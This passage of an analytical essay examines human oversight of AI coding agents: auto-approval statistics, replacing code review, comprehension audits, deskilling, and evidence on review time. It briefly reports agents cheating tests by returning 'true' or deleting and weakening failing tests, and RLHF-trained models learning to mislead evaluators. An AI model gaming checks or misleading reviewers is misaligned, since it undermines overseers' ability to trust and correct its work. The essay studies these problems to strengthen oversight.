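Users chose between manual approval and auto mode rather than being assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. People working on production systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there have worse consequences, in which case the manual group had more opportunities for serious harm. Auto mode also requires fairly recent models, so some of the manual sessions may have used older, more error-prone agents. Other differences could have made auto mode look worse. For example, its sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more time to do damage.

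Looking only at flagged sessions creates a further problem. The share of all sessions with detected serious harm is the share that the safety systems flag, multiplied by the share of flagged sessions that contain such harm. Suppose they flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions:

| Mode | Sessions flagged | Flagged sessions with serious harm | Serious harm per 100,000 sessions |
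|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 0.1% | 6.3% | 6.3 |
| Auto mode | 0.3% | 2.4% | 7.2 |

The flagging rates in the table are invented, but they show that auto mode could have the better percentage and still do more harm per session. This happens whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, which they might do if a blocked attempt looks alarming even though no harm followed. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

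Even a perfect comparison of these groups would measure manual approval as people practise it, including hurried clicks and perhaps commands that a standing rule allowed to run without a prompt. That is the right comparison for choosing a default, but it is weak evidence of how well a reviewer would judge a dangerous command if they took their time.

Anthropic also sells the product, chose the sessions and used a model to grade them. It paid outside firms to run some of its other tests, though, including an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in that experiment, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's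 safety claims. Auto mode is probably safer than habitual clicking, but the 6.3% and 2.4% figures are poor estimates of how much safer it is.

### Removing people from code review

Fewer prompts also mean more finished work to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, though people who choose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company and found that 62% already had difficulty keeping up with the code they were expected or wanted to review, while 18% did not. If screening commands only moves the bottleneck to pull requests, the next step is to automate pull request review too.

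StrongDM, which makes security software, has replaced human code review with automated checks. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, its co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) gives two rules for the company's AI team: humans must not write code, and humans must not review it. The team first relied on ordinary tests, but its agents cheated, for example by writing code that simply returned "true". It now uses "scenarios", which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase to keep them hidden from the agents. The agents' software runs through these scenarios thousands of times an hour, using copies the team built of services such as Slack and Google Drive. The team measures success by the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user, which AI models help to judge.

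A person reading code could never try that many cases. But the scenarios cover only situations that a person chose or a model generated, and McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers. People at StrongDM still decide what the software should do, but they no longer read the code to look for behavior they didn't ask for.

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues for replacing routine human code review with automated checks. He says developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and authors often wait more than a day for comments. He argues that this brings little benefit when an agent produces hundreds of plausible lines, because a person cannot find the subtle errors just by reading and so approves the code because it looks right and the tests pass. Agents, he argues, can read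 the whole project, run the tests and fix what they find, and they don't get tired. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

Monperrus's case against hurried review is convincing, but it doesn't follow that nobody should review. He cites a study at Microsoft which found that code reviews rarely catch deep faults. Fagan's much slower inspections at Aetna found most of the known errors, so the failure of quick reviews could equally be a reason to spend more time on fewer changes. Monperrus also presents no new experiment, and much of his evidence about agents' ability comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The best agents solve more than 80% of them, which shows that agents can write good fixes but doesn't directly measure how often one agent catches another's mistakes.

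Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. He suggests using several reviewers, possibly built on different models, and requiring them to agree. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. If each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

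Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. If they miss exactly the same faults, 20% do, and the second reviewer adds nothing. A human reviewer with a mediocre catch rate could therefore be more useful than a second excellent model, if the person notices different things.

### Who answers for unreviewed code

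Someone also has to take responsibility when the code does harm. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), a Stanford Law School commentary on StrongDM, argues that the company's rules reverse the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, requires every AI-generated change to have a human owner and a developer's approval before it is merged, according to its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. OWASP does not accept an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute. It also warns that tests written by the same agent as the code give no independent assurance, because agents sometimes delete failing tests or weaken them until they pass. StrongDM's separate scenarios partly address that warning, but not the requirement for a human owner.

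Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, voted on AI-assisted contributions in August 2026. Under the winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors are expected to "understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify" AI output before they submit it, and they remain accountable for the result. A proposal to ban AI-assisted contributions failed, with 144 voters ranking it above "none of the above" and 257 ranking it below. The winning text places the duty to review on the person who submits the work and doesn't require a second person to approve it. That is looser than the policy Newman and colleagues describe, in which OWASP and Debian require human review of every pull request.

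Monperrus replies that ethical responsibility belongs in deciding what software should do and in monitoring it after release, and that companies can govern AI reviewers as they govern other automated checks. An organisation can name an owner for code that nobody has read. That owner has a reason to insist on good tests, but no direct knowledge of the code they are responsible for.

Requiring a person to approve every change also doesn't give that person more time to review. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* cites an analysis of more than 300 code repositories by the security company OX Security. The analysis found that AI-written code was no worse than human code line for line, but there was much more of it, and careful reading was among the first things teams dropped. OWASP nevertheless treats approval as a sign that the developer has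 "reviewed and understood the change", which a developer with a growing queue may be unable to do.

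## The case that approval requires understanding

OWASP holds that approval means the developer has understood the change. If so, neither a minimum review time nor automated checks can guarantee that an approval is meaningful, because a developer can spend an hour on a pull request that passes every test and still be unable to say what the change does.

The argument is strongest for detecting faults. More review time brings a reviewer's catch rate closer to *a*, the share of faults they could recognise, but only understanding raises *a*. Someone who doesn't know that a refund must never exceed the original payment can read the refund code all afternoon without seeing that it breaks the rule. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, overseers must have the right information, notice the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. A minimum review time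 mostly helps them notice the signs.

Automated checks also depend on someone's understanding. Someone has to know the refund rule to tell whether the tests cover it. And when the software fails in a way the tests didn't check for, a person has to work out which assumption was wrong, with little time to learn the system from scratch.

### Why overseers lose their skills

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced after years of watching. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

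Bainbridge thought knowledge of the process would fade too, because people develop it by using it and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors would have only classroom training. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone called to an emergency has to act without that preparation.

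Companies install a computer because it decides faster and better than an operator, yet they ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The operator can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, only whether its decisions look acceptable. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

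*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies the argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer." People using an agent have to supervise it while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Even experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The agent also does the searching, comparing and debugging that used to maintain their judgement, and newcomers may never acquire that judgement.

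Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Companies often use approvals and completed tasks to measure how well an agent is doing. If a tired reviewer approves a confident summary and the company counts that as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't report any measurements of it.

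There is some evidence for the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average.

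Those experiments show people failing to learn something new, which is different from experts forgetting what they know. The participants also had AI help with the task, whereas developers who write their own code as well as reviewing an agent's might stay in practice. Anthropic's figures don't fit a simple decline either, since experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, though nobody counted the errors those users let through.

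### Friction, rotation and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the reviewer's job. The software should add deliberate friction, or steps that make the reviewer think. For example, it could ask reviewers to record their own answer before it shows them the agent's or, before a risky approval, ask what evidence would change their mind. Employers should rotate people between tasks, and between doing the same task with and without AI. They should also separate roles so that nobody oversees work they benefit from approving, and drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, like Cigna's four-minute "handle time".

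Bainbridge suggested letting the operators of an automated plant run it by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice. Bainbridge knew of one such plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

These remedies can work against each other. The developer who directed an agent usually knows the work best and benefits most from its approval. A separate reviewer is more independent but understands less at first and needs time to learn the work. Rotation requires that time again whenever someone moves. Friction added to keep reviewers attentive can also become routine. Bainbridge noted that managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea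 to remedies such as training and procedures, which can themselves make a problem worse.

### A minimum level of understanding

Nobody needs to understand everything about what they approve. How much is enough depends on who needs the understanding, what it concerns and what it is for, according to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026). Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding a person must retain, in a particular field and role, for their oversight to remain meaningful. They define it by three abilities:

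- *Verification* is the ability to test a result beyond whether it looks plausible, for example by finding an unsupported step.
- *Reconstruction* is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure without an automated summary.
- *Boundary awareness* is the ability to recognise that evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop the work or refer it to someone else.

Strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another. A reviewer who is good at spotting errors but never stops the work when evidence is missing is still below the threshold. Lin and colleagues want employers to test people periodically without AI help. A software engineer might have to diagnose a planted bug, or explain which conditions must always hold in the system and what happens if they don't. The engineer wouldn't have to remember the programming language's syntax.

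Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. While the AI works well, its users' gaps in understanding don't show, because the tests pass and the changes ship. Then something unusual happens and nobody can diagnose it. Lin and colleagues may be right, but they don't measure a threshold for any job. Understanding could also decline gradually, and if failures were too rare to reveal the decline, an employer would see the same apparent collapse.

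Their conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on a sharp threshold. If an employer cannot keep its overseers sufficiently informed, they are only there to take the blame, so it should redesign the work, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone able to carry it.

### An oral examination for AI developers

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues turned the idea of unaided tests into a procedure with consequences by designing comprehension audits for frontier AI companies, where agents already do much of the work. According to Anthropic figures they cite, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. The person could do all of that without understanding the result.

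An auditor picks a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. It may span hundreds of commits and many pull requests. Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or show signs of hurried review, and others at random. They study the code, documents and decision records before telling the people responsible.

The meeting has to happen on short notice, before the team has time to fill serious gaps in its knowledge. If the team misses the deadline, the contribution goes on hold until the meeting happens.

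*Examination.* The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last at most 90 minutes. The team explains what the contribution does, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to analyse it or produce answers, and they must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work. The depth expected varies by subject:

| Understanding expected | Subjects |
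|---|---|
| Thorough | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results |
| No more than the field as a whole has | Inner workings of AI models, root causes of their behaviour |

The possible grades are pass, fail, and a conditional pass that requires the team to close certain gaps by a deadline. One critical gap is enough for the team to fail.

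If a team fails an audit, the company must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands it. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. The team can appeal, but the halt stays in force during the appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional case, which they had Claude Fable draft. A team has built software that runs many versions of an experiment and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every pull request, and the automated tests pass. The team lead explains the design well. The auditor asks what happens when a run stops early, and the lead says the software excludes it. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing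 scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

In a second fictional case, an engineer can't justify leaving out an odd result but can explain what happened and what the team decided. The team passes with recommendations, because the auditors are testing understanding and not the quality of the science. This keeps the test clear, but a team can pass with wrong results, so someone still has to check for errors.

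### Accountability and checking

As a second benefit, Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check agents' work more carefully if they might have to explain it. They cite research on pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes created opportunities for error. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it against other information.

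In the same study, however, the researchers also tried to make pilots accountable, and this had no significant effect on performance. Accountability was linked to checking only when they later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. This may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. But Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

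An oral examination on their own work might make people feel more accountable than an experimenter's instructions do. But Bodkin and colleagues also want the audits to be blameless, with no effect on performance reviews. That should make people more honest about what they don't know, but it may weaken the pressure to find out. Only a trial could show which effect is larger.

### The difficulty of testing the audits

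No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, with no power to halt work. They estimate that it would take two auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff 150 hours, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. The staff figure leaves out setting up the auditors' access and, more importantly, the time people would need to understand their work well enough to pass.

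The pilot might not show whether the audits work. If auditors find few gaps, the staff may understand their work well or the examination may be too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot can't distinguish between the two. One of their criteria for success is also weaker than it looks. They want two auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. Suppose 95% of ratings are passes. Two auditors who handed out passes at random at that rate would agree on

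$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$$

of them. High agreement proves little when nearly everyone passes, just as a high approval rate proves little when nearly all requests are good. A better trial would include some teams known to have gaps, to see whether the auditors find them.

### What people approve without understanding

People already approve many things they don't fully understand. Company directors sign accounts that specialists prepare, and programmers use compilers whose output they never read. It would be odd to call all of these approvals meaningless.

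The director, though, relies on an accountant who understands the accounts and can answer questions about them. When an agent writes code that nobody reads, there may be no such person to ask. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The compiler is a harder case, because programmers trust it for its record and testing, and agents could in principle earn trust the same way. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone makes a strong, evidence-based case that it is safe. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent acts on its own in varied situations, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail.

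A team on a large project may collectively understand things that no single member does. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and require only that at least one person can answer for each important aspect. But dividing knowledge this way can leave gaps between the parts. If five people each know a different one of five components, nobody knows both sides of any of the ten possible connections between components. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* adds that a store of answers doesn't amount to collective understanding unless people can connect it to what they know and do. A person who approves a team's work therefore has to know whom to ask, and those people have to talk to each other.

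Understanding also takes time that an employer could spend on other work. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid worsened performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Lin and colleagues reply that short exercises are often enough and that employers should reserve the most demanding steps for novel, uncertain or high-stakes work. Bodkin and colleagues likewise limit their proposal to frontier AI research for now. These limits make the view much more convincing, since it is reasonable to insist that someone understands how a company trains its most powerful model but wasteful to examine people on every spelling correction.

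### Keeping agents to a pace people can follow

If approval requires understanding, agents should not produce important work faster than people can absorb it. Bainbridge similarly concluded that if an operator has to monitor the details of decisions made by a computer controlling an industrial plant, the computer must use methods and work at a rate the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A comprehension audit would slow a team down when its members could no longer explain their work, while other proposals for pacing AI development would limit computing power or delay the use of new models in research.

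People also forget, and agents rewrite code that people had learned. Let *S* be the number of lines a person currently understands, *A* the number they absorb each week, and δ the share of their knowledge that they lose each week through forgetting and rewriting. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = A - \delta S, \qquad \text{which settles at} \quad S^{*} = \frac{A}{\delta}$$

At 200 lines an hour and Fagan's four hours a day, one person can read 4,000 lines in a five-day week. If they lose 2% of their knowledge of the code each week, a figure chosen only for illustration, they can keep up with a system of 200,000 lines. If agents rewrite the code so quickly that the loss rises to 10%, the limit falls to 40,000 lines. Faster agents create more code to learn and make existing knowledge outdated sooner.

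Reading every line is the slowest way to understand a system, and a reviewer who focuses on its design and the conditions that must always hold could cover much more. If agents wrote code that took half as long to understand, the same reviewers could also keep up with twice as much of it.

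## Does more review time catch more errors?

Slowing agents down only helps if reviewers catch more errors when they have more time. In code review and medicine, people who take longer tend to find more errors. But this doesn't show that the extra time helps, because careful reviewers may also be slower, and describing an error takes time. Experiments in which researchers set the review time avoid both problems. Extra time helped in most of them, though a hospital that set a minimum review time for its doctors saw no benefit.

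### Reading speed and defects in code

Some statistical evidence supports reading code at 200 lines an hour. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs. The developers followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which people review their own work before testing it. Review speed was a significant factor in how many defects they removed, even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or slower, reviews found more than half of the defects in the code and nearly two-thirds of those in the designs.

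The analysis allowed for ability, which weakens the objection that good developers both read slowly and find more defects. But the developers chose their own speed, and some may have slowed down on programs they already suspected of being faulty. They were also reviewing code they had written, so they didn't need time to get oriented, whereas someone reviewing an agent's pull request does. Even at the recommended speed, reviewers miss many defects, so someone who spent six hours on the 1,200-line pull request in the earlier example could still miss many.

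SmartBear's study at Cisco is harder to interpret. SmartBear sells code review software. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers used it to review every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing system. The company's account on CM Crossroads, a website for software developers, covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines, an average of about 1,280 lines per review. SmartBear advises reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that anyone who exceeds 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

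SmartBear judged reviews by defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, quotes the main result from the full study: 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had a below-average defect density. This result is less decisive than it sounds. In the 300 reviews that SmartBear examined closely, 61% turned up no defects, so at least 61% of all reviews, fast and slow together, were below average.

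The arithmetic also exaggerates the effect of speed. If a reviewer finds *D* defects in *L* lines over *T* hours, then

$$\text{defect density} = \frac{D}{L}, \qquad \text{reading speed} = \frac{L}{T}$$

Because *L* appears in both speed and density, long changes tend to combine a high speed with a low density, even if review time makes no difference. Suppose two reviewers each spend half an hour and find three defects, one in a change of 100 lines and the other in a change of 600. The first read 200 lines an hour and found 30 defects per 1,000 lines. The second read 1,200 lines an hour and found 5 per 1,000. The slower reviewer therefore looks six times as effective. It is plausible that the longer change contained more defects and that its reviewer missed more, but SmartBear counted only the defects that reviewers found, so its data cannot confirm this.

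The number of defects found per hour is more useful. SmartBear tells teams to expect about 15 an hour, and 94% of reviews stayed below 20 whatever the size of the change. If the rate is constant, a reviewer who spends twice as long finds twice as many defects, at least until the reviewer gets tired or the defects run out. At 15 an hour, the reviewer in the earlier example would find three defects in 12 minutes. At the Cisco average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, the change in that example would yield about 38, although SmartBear counted as a defect anything the author changed because of the review, however minor.

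SmartBear also recommends spending at least five minutes on every change, even a single line. The Cisco data don't test that rule, because developers at Cisco chose their own pace. A lack of reported defects is also hard to interpret. In about 15% of the reviews, authors had added notes explaining their changes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in that code. The authors may have corrected their mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. After reading a sample of these reviews, SmartBear settled on the first explanation, but Conley found the second more believable.

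Hidden causes can mislead researchers in the same way when they study defects after release. Rigby (2020) notes that changes with no review discussion tend to involve files with many past defects, and that such files go on to have more. Researchers who compared changes with and without discussion could blame the lack of discussion for defects that the files' history would have predicted.

Random assignment would deal with this, and it is possible in a working software team. Porter and colleagues randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection during a live development project. Inspections with two reviewers were no less effective than those with four. However, the experiment varied the number of reviewers but not how long each one spent reviewing.

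There is even less evidence on AI-written work. Kamalı and colleagues cite research finding that AI-generated contributions need more rounds of review than human-written ones, but rounds vary in length, so the number of rounds doesn't measure review time. A team that plants errors to estimate τ, as suggested earlier, would learn more about the effect of review time if it also assigned review times at random.

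### Less time to judge a machine's advice

Psychologists have run such experiments on people who receive advice from a machine. They make some of the advice wrong and count how often people follow it.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had online participants prescribe medicines to sick aliens by applying written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a 60-second countdown for each alien but could keep working after it ran out, and the others saw no clock. Participants saw the AI's advice either at the start or after giving an answer, which they could then change.

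| Advice | Clock | Seconds per alien | Score | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 66% | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 51% | – |
| Shown at the start | No | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Shown at the start | Yes | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Shown after an answer | No | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Shown after an answer | Yes | 55 | 76% | 44% |

When people saw the advice at the start, time pressure nearly halved the time they took and lowered their score by only three points. But they also followed 59% of the AI's bad advice, compared with 41% without time pressure. This barely affected the score because the AI was usually right and a second-best medicine earned half marks. With a more reliable AI, it would affect the score even less.

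In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock, and the clock had no significant effect on how often they followed bad advice. One likely reason is that people kept hurrying after the clock disappeared. If reviewers behave the same way, those who rush approvals before a deadline may keep rushing afterwards.

People also search less accurately under time pressure. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag contained a gun or a knife. Participants uncovered the image a piece at a time with a mouse. Those with 10 seconds were right 90.4% of the time and those with 5 seconds 83.7%, and most of the difference came from missed weapons. Some of those misses may have come from bags that participants hadn't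 finished checking, because running out of time counted as answering "no weapon".

The weapon was usually in the same quarter of the image. When it was somewhere else, people with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate, while people with 10 seconds were just as accurate. A developer in a hurry may likewise go straight to the parts of a program that usually cause trouble and miss a fault elsewhere.

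Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. Rieger and Manzey (2022) later ran an experiment with limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. According to Salatino, participants agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. The experiment suggests that the timing of the advice matters. When the advice came before participants inspected the bag, the shorter limit made them less accurate with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for people working without the aid. Similarly, Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure followed less bad advice if they had already committed to an answer.

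More time can also make people perform worse if the machine is better at the task than they are. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it or better. Someone reviewing a very reliable agent's work could similarly use extra time to find reasons to reject good work.

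### More time to judge it

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of making people take longer over decisions. Their 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and a prediction from an AI they were told was 85% accurate. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction of medium difficulty, so that a participant who knew the task had good reason to disagree. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early.

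Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Disagreement with the other predictions stayed at around 10%, which suggests that the extra time made people more discerning, not just more likely to disagree. The size of the gain is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, so the gain from 15 more seconds could be anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points.

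A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. This time the AI made its own mistakes, and participants had three facts about each student that it lacked. One group got 25 seconds for cases in which the AI was unsure and 10 seconds for the rest. These are the results for the cases in which the AI was both unsure and wrong:

| What participants had | Time for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
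| AI prediction, same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, and told how confident the AI was | 25 seconds | 43.8% |
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |

Increasing review time from 17.5 to 25 seconds added about one point. Hiding the AI's prediction added another 24 points, with no extra time. Telling people that the AI was unsure helped somewhat, but every group that got this information also got extra time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group that saw the AI's predictions, partly because people who had only 10 seconds for the confident predictions disagreed with them more often, even when the predictions were correct.

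The two experiments differ in how easily participants could recognize the errors. The first used reversed predictions chosen so that people could tell they were wrong, and more time helped them do so. Real mistakes are often harder to recognize, and 25 seconds was not enough to overcome the influence of an answer already on the screen.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. The 199 people in their analysis looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. In one design, participants waited 30 seconds for its suggestion while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image. In another, they had to answer before they saw the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. When the AI was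 wrong, people using these three designs removed the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

This is weaker evidence for a forced wait than it seems, because Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three designs together and found no significant differences between them. The 16-point improvement therefore doesn't measure the effect of the wait alone. The designs also only partly offset the harm from wrong AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, 27% of answers under these designs named the right ingredient, compared with 8% with an immediate suggestion and 49% with no AI.

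The wait also came before the suggestion, when people had little to do except form their own view. A minimum review time for a pull request usually starts after the agent answers, which is closer to Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment. To copy the helpful part of the delay, a reviewer would spend the first few minutes with only the task description, deciding what a good solution should do before opening the agent's code.

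### Answers trained to please

Nobody had trained the machines in these experiments to make their mistakes persuasive, but training on people's ratings could do that by accident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge an answer. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but evaluators wrongly accepted its incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems.

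If that result held for today's agents, reviewers would each year catch a smaller share of errors in the same number of minutes. But the models were small by current standards, and other researchers who later checked the code reported serious bugs in the training set-up. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe is still plausible, but Wen and colleagues' figures are poor evidence of its size. Wen and colleagues also did not give any evaluators hours instead of minutes, so they could not show whether a longer review would have exposed the wrong answers.

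### Minimum times in colonoscopy

Medicine has tried minimum review times on a large scale. In a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the bowel and inspects the lining while pulling it back. One purpose is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The withdrawal takes several minutes, and a doctor who hurries may miss a growth hidden behind a fold.

Barclay and colleagues (2006), in *Colonoscopic Withdrawal Times and Adenoma Detection during Screening Colonoscopy*, compared 12 experienced doctors over 2,053 screening examinations. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes withdrawing the scope found growths in 28.3% of patients, while faster doctors found them in 11.8%. Because removing growths lengthens an examination, the researchers calculated each doctor's average time only from examinations in which nothing was removed. The comparison doesn't show whether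 the slower doctors found more because they took longer or because they were also more careful in other ways.

Sawhney and colleagues (2008) studied a hospital that told its doctors to take at least seven minutes to withdraw the scope during a colonoscopy. Over 23,910 examinations by 42 doctors, the share that met the rule rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the detection of polyps, the wider class of growths that includes adenomas, did not improve.

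A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose time alone explained the 16.5-point gap between Barclay's fast and slow doctors. The rule changed about 35% of examinations, so the hospital should have found growths in roughly

$$0.35 \times 16.5 \approx 5.8$$

more patients out of every 100. The two studies used different time limits and counted different growths, so the comparison is loose, but with almost 24,000 examinations a rise of that size would have been hard to miss. Some of the advantage of Barclay's slow doctors therefore probably came from something other than time.

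But time does have its own effect. Zhao and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a withdrawal of at least nine minutes or at least six. Doctors found adenomas in 36.6% of patients in the nine-minute group and 27.1% in the six-minute group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that better doctors or sicker patients explain the difference. However, the doctors knew which group each patient was in, so they may have looked harder during the longer examinations.

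These results don't necessarily conflict, because the rule at Sawhney's hospital may have added much less time than the three minutes separating the minimum times in Zhao's trial. Most examinations at the hospital already lasted at least seven minutes, and many of the others may have fallen just short. If a typical rushed examination went from six and a half minutes to seven, the rule added 30 seconds to about a third of all examinations. Some of Sawhney's doctors may also have inspected at their usual speed and then waited until seven minutes had passed.

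Barclay's group got better results from a rule that also told doctors how to use the time. In a study published in 2008, the same practice adopted an eight-minute minimum together with specific inspection techniques, and the share of patients in whom doctors found growths rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. This was a before-and-after comparison of both changes together, so it can't separate the effect of the extra minutes from that of the techniques. Sawhney's hospital, by contrast, may have left doctors to work out for themselves how to use the extra time.

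### Where the gains flatten

In Zhao's trial, doctors who spent three extra minutes per patient found adenomas in 9.5 more patients out of every 100. That is about 32 minutes of a doctor's time for each additional patient, which seems worthwhile if it prevents even an occasional cancer. Most adenomas never become cancer, though, so the number of additional finds doesn't show how much harm was prevented. Similarly, a reviewer who spends longer on a pull request may find mainly minor problems.

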